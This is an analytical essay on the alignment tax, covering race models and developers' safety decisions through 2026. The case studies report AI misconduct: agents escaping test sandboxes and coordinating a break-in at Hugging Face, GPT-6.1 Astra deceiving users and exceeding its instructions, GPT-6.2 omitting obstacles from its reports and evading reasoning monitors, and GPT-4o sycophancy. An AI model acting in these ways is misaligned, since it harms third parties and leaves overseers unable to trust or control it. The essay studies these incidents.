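Across all 18 models in the study, the rank correlation between capability and safety is only about 0.1. Among OpenAI's six models, the more capable of any two is always safer, while among Meta's three it is always less safe. Three models are too few to establish a pattern for Meta, and Llama 3.1 8B may have scored well on safety partly because it was too weak to finish the harmful tasks, since AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish between refusing a task and failing at it.

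Safety and capability can be positively correlated across released models even when safety training makes every model less capable. Suppose four companies start with models that all score 30 on safety. The richer companies start with more capable models and do more safety training, and each ten-point gain in safety lowers capability by one point. If the richer companies' initial lead in capability is larger than the extra capability they lose in training, their released models will be both safer and more capable.

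| Company (invented) | Capability before | Capability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 49 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 58 | 30 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 67 | 30 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 76 | 30 | 70 |

Safety training made all four released models worse at ordinary tasks, even though their safety and capability scores have a correlation of +1. Across the four models, capability rises by nine points for every ten points of safety, so someone who saw only these scores might wrongly conclude that safety training improves models.

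The general condition is simple. Let $B$ be a model's capability before safety training, $S$ its safety afterwards, and $k$ the capability lost per point of safety gained. If all models start equally safe, the capability of the released models is $C = B - kS$ plus a constant, and

$$\operatorname{Cov}(C,S) = \operatorname{Cov}(B,S) - k\operatorname{Var}(S).$$

The correlation is positive whenever $\operatorname{Cov}(B,S)/\operatorname{Var}(S)$ is greater than $k$. In the example this ratio is 1 and $k$ is 0.1, so the correlation would disappear only if safety training reduced capability ten times as much. The correlation can also mislead in the other direction. If the companies with the weakest models did the most safety training, it would be negative even if the training didn't reduce capability at all.

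## Formal models of what developers gain by paying for safety

A developer that accepts weaker performance for safety bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with its rivals and the public, because an AI disaster would hurt them too. Formal models of this situation show when companies would adopt a safety measure voluntarily and how small its alignment tax would have to be.

### Two developers and a shared risk

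Suppose two companies are each considering a safety measure that lowers performance and so costs the adopter $6 million in sales. Each company that adopts it also makes an industry-wide scandal less likely, which is worth $4 million to each company. The table gives the change in profits in millions of dollars, with company A first.

| | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | +2, +2 | −2, +4 |
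| A skips | +4, −2 | 0, 0 |

Both companies would prefer that both adopt. But each earns $2 million more by skipping, whatever the other does, so neither adopts.

If the measure instead improves performance and adds $1 million in sales, each company gains $5 million by adopting it, whatever the other does, and nobody has to require it. Both would still adopt at a tax of $3 million, because each adoption is worth $4 million to the company that makes it. In general, if a measure costs $c$ and each adoption is worth $b$ to each of $n$ companies, a company adopts on its own when $c<b$, and all of them prefer universal adoption to none when $c<nb$. The dilemma exists only between those limits, which here means costs between $4 million and $8 million.

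This solves the problem only for that measure. If a second measure still costs $6 million, both companies will skip it. Even a binding agreement between them could leave out measures that society wants. For example, if a measure costs $9 million and each adoption also saves the public $20 million, the companies would agree to skip it, because together they gain only $8 million from each adoption.

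*Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) discusses two remedies for the tax, which the EA Forum's entry on the subject explains. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align or making existing kinds easier to align. In the example, an agreement would get both companies to pay the $6 million, while research might bring the cost below $4 million.

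A government could also pay part of the tax. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* finds that subsidising the more safety-conscious developer is typically better if its competitor sees almost no risk of disaster. When their beliefs about the risk are closer, the better choice is unclear, and it is sometimes the less cautious developer.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c-s$ wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity between teams.

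Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $es$ more than letting a rival win. But with probability $1/n$ the team would have won anyway, and it now faces an extra risk $\varepsilon$ of disaster. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, these effects balance:

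$$\frac{es}{\mu}=\frac1n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

up to the maximum of 1. Extra teams reduce safety because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one that suffers from its own lack of caution. Cutting safety still improves its chance of winning by just as much.

The table applies the model's formulas with $e=1$ and $\mu=4$.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
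|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% |

In this model, knowing rivals' capabilities adds danger because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When teams know only their own capability, the weak teams take the largest risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

These patterns have exceptions. With two teams, $e=0.5$ and $\mu=1$, the risk is 42% if everyone's capability is public and 56% if each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when capabilities are private. With $e=1$ and $\mu=10$, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. *Information in risky technology races* presents a later model, which suggests that public knowledge of capabilities is beneficial, at least early in development, partly because teams may discover they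 are far apart and compete less. The paper cautions against relying too much on any one model, including its own.

The danger in all these cases comes from the assumption that safety slows a team down. If safety raised a team's score, cutting it would lower both the chance of winning and the chance of success. Every team would then choose complete safety, regardless of how many rivals it had or what it knew about them.

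### When cheaper safety leads to more speed

Reducing the tax may not reduce the risk, because developers can respond by taking more chances. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains this with a 2022 model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every developer. Years later, the systems in use could be as dangerous as before, because developers used the added safety to push performance further. This is called risk compensation, and it also occurs when drivers with seat belts drive faster. It usually cancels only part of a safety gain, but competition can make it cancel all of it.

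A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows when each happens. Suppose a breakthrough gives every team an amount $b$ of safety without slowing it down, on top of precautions $q$ that do. Total safety is $s=q+b$, and the team with the highest $c-q$ wins. As long as teams still take some precautions, the balance derived above keeps total safety at $\mu/(en)$, which is 0.4 with five teams, $e=1$ and $\mu=2$.

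| Free safety $b$ | Precautions $q$ | Total safety $s$ | Share of the free safety that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | none |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | none |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | one third |

Teams cancel out all of the free safety if they have enough precautions left to drop. They cancel only part of it if it exceeds those precautions, and none of it if they took no precautions to begin with. In Trager and colleagues' model, the corresponding limit is a performance boundary, beyond which improving performance is prohibitively expensive. Developers who care little about safety are already at this boundary, so a safety breakthrough may help most in their case. If developers are somewhat careful, only a large breakthrough is sure to help.

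The result also depends on the kind of breakthrough. If it halved the speed that teams lose for each unit of safety, the same five teams would double their safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and go no faster. Complete cancellation therefore happens only in some cases. Modeling Cooperation also mentions a case in which a safety improvement increases total risk, but considers it highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. More realistically, safety research may help developers build better technology, which would move the boundary outwards and bring back some risk compensation.

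### Models from 2026

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. A firm that quit would still suffer if a rival's AI caused a disaster, so it may as well try to win. More resources per firm always bring the technology sooner. When there are few firms, more resources can also make it safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety.

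The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model which implies that rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that this depends on the size of the commercial prize. When one of three labs becomes slightly more restrained, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps without winning it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

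Gan also separates two reasons for racing. Each lab counts only its share of the danger it creates, as in the two-company example, and each wants to win the prize. In the table, three labs develop AI from the point where it automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly risk rates over this period, and a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard by at least the amount shown.

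| Situation | Hazard a month's delay must remove | Length of the period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race for the prize | 0.083 | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.0075 | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.0025 | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The contest's share of the extra risk depends on the order of the calculation. It is 91% if Gan removes the contest first and 39% if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it creates. The safer conclusion is that the two reasons reinforce each other, since removing either one greatly reduces the risk. Raising every lab's safety research from 5%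 to 25% of compute helps less in this scenario, lowering the probability from 75% to 54%.

Cooperation looks easier in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms whose profits both end if either causes a disaster. When the risk is high compared with the profit from advancing, each firm wants to stop if the other stops. Skipping safety is then no longer always the best choice, and the firms mainly need trust and a quick way to check on each other. If each firm strongly doubts that its rival would ever stop, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can have a drawback because it gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

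*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down as well as stop, while safety research advances at a fraction $g$ of the fastest possible development speed. If the firms start level with safety and their profits would grow at a rate $a$ when both race, keeping pace with safety is worth more to them than racing when the effective rate of disaster exceeds $(1-g)a$. With profits growing by 10% a year, that threshold is 5% a year if safety advances at half of full speed and 2% if it advances at four fifths. The threshold falls because firms give up less profit growth when they keep pace with faster safety research. Even if safety research advances almost as fast as development can, firms may still race when the risk is low enough. Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

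Experimental evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' unsafe choices depended on the state of the competition, not on the level of risk. By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, predicts that a state that is behind will often wait until it catches up before using a risky technology. The experiment suggests that the pressure to compete matters at least as much as the models assume, though volunteers in a game may behave differently from companies or governments.

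### The argument that profitable safety will spread

If paying the tax is so hard, researchers might look for safety techniques that raise performance. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, argued for this in its 2024 essay *The case for a negative alignment tax*. The argument has these steps:

1. Companies will keep building more capable AI because so much money is at stake.
2. They adopt whatever keeps them competitive, even if they care little about safety.
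3. Some techniques make AI both safer and more capable because of how they work.
4. Companies will therefore adopt those techniques without anyone requiring it, so researchers should look for more of them.

The conclusion follows for the techniques in step 3, and the essay accepts that other trade-offs will remain. Such techniques are hard to find. Besides RLHF, the essay cites OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as evidence that rewarding each step of reasoning improves both safety and capability, but OpenAI didn't say in its public documentation whether it had trained o1 this way. The essay also reports a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capability and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. The survey measured opinion, so it doesn't show how often the two go together. In 2025 AE Studio added a comparison with solar power,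 which investment turned from an expensive ideal into a cheap source of energy, but a given safety technique won't necessarily become cheaper with scale as solar did.

Several readers objected that the essay mixes different kinds of tax. It cites GPT-4 as both more useful and more aligned than its base model, but following instructions counts as both usefulness and alignment. One reader's example of a real tax was a base model that sometimes writes professional code with a hidden backdoor, and an aligned version that reliably writes amateurish code without backdoors. Another pointed out that the same money might improve performance more if spent elsewhere. This weakens step 4, because a competitive company compares a technique with its best alternative, not with doing nothing. The essay's defenders replied that some alignment techniques may be the best available way to improve certain capabilities.

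Companies can also adopt only the profitable part of a technique. One reader gave the example of an agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more useful, but also checking whether it is ethical takes slightly longer, so a company could keep only the first check. A company that adopts both checks might cite the added safety as a reason to drop slower precautions, as the teams did in the table on free safety.

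A further objection is that capability gains can make the danger arrive sooner. In Gan's scenario, bringing the end of the period forward by a month adds about 6% to the cumulative hazard at racing speed, so a technique that saved a month would have to remove at least that much hazard to avoid a net increase. The figure depends on people learning about safety in the meantime. If they learned nothing, delay would only add time at risk. AE Studio replies that companies are rushing ahead anyway, so they should use techniques that also improve safety.

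RLHF is the main test of this disagreement, and Christiano worked on it from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defended that work against arguments that it had done more harm than good. But he also wrote that such research isn't automatically beneficial and that progress in RLHF shouldn't by default count as progress in alignment. He argued that RLHF mattered little commercially at the time, since training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well. One commenter disagreed, crediting most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimating that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as a $10 billion investment.

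If Christiano is right about RLHF's commercial value, it did little to speed up AI, but it is also a poor example of a safety technique that companies couldn't ignore. If the commenter is right, RLHF is a much better example, but it also accelerated the race. Another participant in the discussion thought the team behind ChatGPT would probably have built RLHF or something equally good without the early safety research. In that case, safety researchers deserve less credit for RLHF and less blame for any acceleration it caused.

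## What developers have done when safety cost them or paid them

Companies adopted RLHF because customers liked the result. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in its API, the service through which other companies use its models, even though it scored below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained in a similar way, that November. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later. Part of that success came from offering a simple chat page for free, so it doesn't show how much RLHF contributed by itself.

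### Flattery that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI explained why in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One cause was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

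To see how this can happen, consider an invented example in which the main reward is 1.0 for a frank answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while users rate the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 1.0. If the ratings count for a fifth of the total, the frank answer scores 0.90 and the flattering one 0.68. If they count for half, the frank answer scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.80, so training starts to favour flattery.

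OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, that users in the trial were also more likely to come back every day. When OpenAI later withdrew the update, it gave up a version that had done better on a measure it cared about.

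OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% on its own tests. The company removed GPT-4o at the same time, but users protested so strongly that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. According to the same investigation, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the protests don't show how many people missed the flattery itself, but they make it hard to argue that users reliably reward a safer assistant.

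### Waiting to release

One of the first safety delays may also have been the most expensive on record. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to do more safety testing and partly for fear of starting a race. ChatGPT came out that November and started a race. When Anthropic released Claude to the public the following March, ChatGPT was already widely known. Nobody can say how Claude would have done if it had come first, since Anthropic was then a small company with little computing power to serve millions of users.

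In July 2025, OpenAI also indefinitely postponed its first open-weight language model in years, about a week before the planned launch. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports that chief executive Sam Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests because weights can't be pulled back once they are out. The delay lasted less than a month. The two resulting GPT-OSS models did well in Li and colleagues' safety comparison, though this doesn't show that the delay helped.

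Developers sometimes have reasons besides safety for giving up a product. In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely halted a sexually explicit version of ChatGPT, saying it wanted to research how intimate chats affect users. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) describes the project as another "side quest" that the company had shelved, which suggests that OpenAI gave up less by halting it than it would have by halting a core product.

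### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026).

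OpenAI responded by stopping some of its training. Its second reason for caution, given in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, was early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Anthropic, its main rival, did not do the same. Days earlier, it had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public.

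More interruptions followed in the autumn. The table combines reports from Fortune, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

| What OpenAI held up | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for models due for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face break-in |
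| Its largest planned training run | Still on hold in mid-August | Break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | "A certain number of weeks" | The pause, then extra safety work |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | Poor results in alignment tests |

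The last case is the clearest example of a developer giving up a finished product. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

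OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new Astra model, depending on the planned release day.

OpenAI's loss in those weeks is harder to estimate, because it doesn't appear to have published the cancelled model's scores. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. The replacement scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures cited by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. If GPT-6.1 was similar, the delay deprived customers of a much cheaper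 model for several weeks.

On the other hand, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan earlier in September because GPT-6 Astra was using so much computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company that can't meet demand for its current model probably loses fewer sales by postponing the next one, unless the next one needs less computing power.

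The alignment results after the delay were underwhelming. OpenAI's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes GPT-6.2 Astra as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The newer model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which is uncomfortably close to the deception that sank GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. It was initially less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI compensated by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them.

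So the delay seems to have produced a model that is more capable than the one already on sale and about as well aligned. Its alignment may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1's, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without GPT-6.1's results on the same tests. OpenAI also warned that the new model's stricter cyber safeguards may get in the way of some customers' legitimate security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

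OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the release, that requiring stronger evidence of safety slows its releases. This is believable, since few companies would want to tell future shareholders that they are slow. Outsiders mostly hear about the models that developers hold back, and only if someone leaks the story or the company sees an advantage in telling it. A model with equally bad results that was released without comment would not appear in this record. Developers also rarely publish the size of the loss, though Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score. The shelving of GPT-6.1 shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay of several weeks, but not how often it does so or how long a delay it would accept.

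### What the break-in cost

The pauses after the break-in could count as an alignment tax, since OpenAI lost two weeks that a company ignoring the break-in would have spent training. They could also count as a result of too little safety, because OpenAI had put too little into containment and would not have lost those weeks if its test environment had held.

The two pauses with known lengths add up to about 25 days. A precaution that delayed every training run by one day would save a developer time overall if it had more than a 4% chance per run of preventing a similar pair of pauses. Adding the pauses is crude because they covered different work, but the calculation also leaves out the delay to GPT-6 Astra, the staff time and the legal consequences.

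California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The complaint covers at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments, and the state wants a court to order safeguards, EconoTimes reports. No court has ruled on the allegations. Hugging Face and the public bore much of the harm, but the risk of having to pay for more of it gives the developer a reason to adopt more expensive precautions voluntarily.

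### When a rival has no safeguards

Developers have also written down what they would do if safety put them at a disadvantage. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to meet four conditions:

- confirm that the risks have actually changed
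- announce the adjustment publicly
- judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. OpenAI has since said the framework is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. But in August 2026 it called the original version, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

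The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, which allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to hold back models until it could guarantee adequate safeguards. TIME reported that the new policy commits Anthropic to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it considers the risk of catastrophe significant, but only while it leads the race.

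The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. It argues that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer uses them. OpenAI's clause is the most specific of the three because it lists what the company has to do before relaxing anything, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met those conditions.

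The argument for such clauses is much stronger for misuse than for accidents. If anyone can download an unprotected model that helps with cyberattacks, a filter on an equally capable model prevents few attacks and still inconveniences legitimate users. But if OpenAI's agents escape and break into another company, the harm is the same even if a rival's agents might have done it too, and each additional careless developer adds to the risk. A clause that covers both kinds of risk lets a developer use a good argument about filters to justify weaker containment.

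The clauses can also work as a conditional promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, each may be willing to stop if the other does, and a public rule about when a company will match its rivals could make that easier. For this to work, the promise has to cover becoming stricter as well as becoming laxer, but the clauses mostly cover becoming laxer.

### Calls for everyone to pay

Some people inside the companies want a rule that would keep any single developer from bearing the burden of safety alone. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Kanchwala reports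 in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman's reply backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands.

Amodei detailed the proposed law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

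The proposed wait is longer than the 17 to 47 days by which OpenAI's autumn release slipped, but it restricts a different activity. A lab could presumably still sell the stronger model during the wait, so it would lose research speed rather than revenue. Because the rule would also bind its domestic rivals, the lab would lose much less ground than OpenAI did by pausing alone. Developers the law doesn't cover would still gain on all of them.

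David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that big companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford. It fits the plan's testing requirements better than its wait. If testing and evaluators cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $200 million. The wait slows whichever company has the strongest model and gives the others time to catch up. How much the rules would burden small companies also depends on where the law sets its threshold, because a firm far from the frontier might not have to comply.

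The companies' requests are also consistent with more ordinary self-interest. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by Altman and company president Greg Brockman, proposes shared standards under which developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each of a series of capability limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the reasoning that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, and that OpenAI's own pause hurt its competitive position. A company that has just been set back this way has good reason to want its rivals held back too. The proposal could still be a good one, since a shared rule can leave every company better off. A more serious weakness is that OpenAI didn't specify the first limit or the evidence needed to pass it.

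### What customers will pay for

If customers paid enough for safety, developers would need fewer rules. Companies that sell AI often say their customers value trust, but independent evidence is scarce and mixed.

In *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, König, Wurster and Siewert (2022) asked people to choose between hypothetical digital assistants with different features and prices. Participants would pay more for an assistant that could explain its decisions, but not for one that was better for the environment. This suggests that people pay for a safeguard when they benefit from it themselves. However, participants did not spend real money, and explainability is only loosely related to safety.

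*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite preference in two experiments with 1,604 people. Some participants discussed conflicts in their own lives with an AI that tended to agree with them. They became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. Yet they rated the agreeable answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again, so a developer that followed these ratings would make its product worse for its users. This fits what happened with GPT-4o, but the evidence here comes from a controlled comparison.

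Kireyev found that refusals can also drive users away. None of this research covers businesses that let agents work with their files and accounts, the customers who matter most to developers' income. These businesses have better reasons to pay for reliability, since an agent that deletes a database or hides a failed task costs them money directly. A useful study would offer companies the same agent with and without a defence against prompt injection, at different prices, and record which they buy.

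Even such customers would pay mainly for protection from harm to themselves. GPT-6.1 deceived its users and exceeded their instructions, which are harms of this kind, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as an ethical one to shelve it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, by contrast, harmed a company that was not buying anything from OpenAI at the time.
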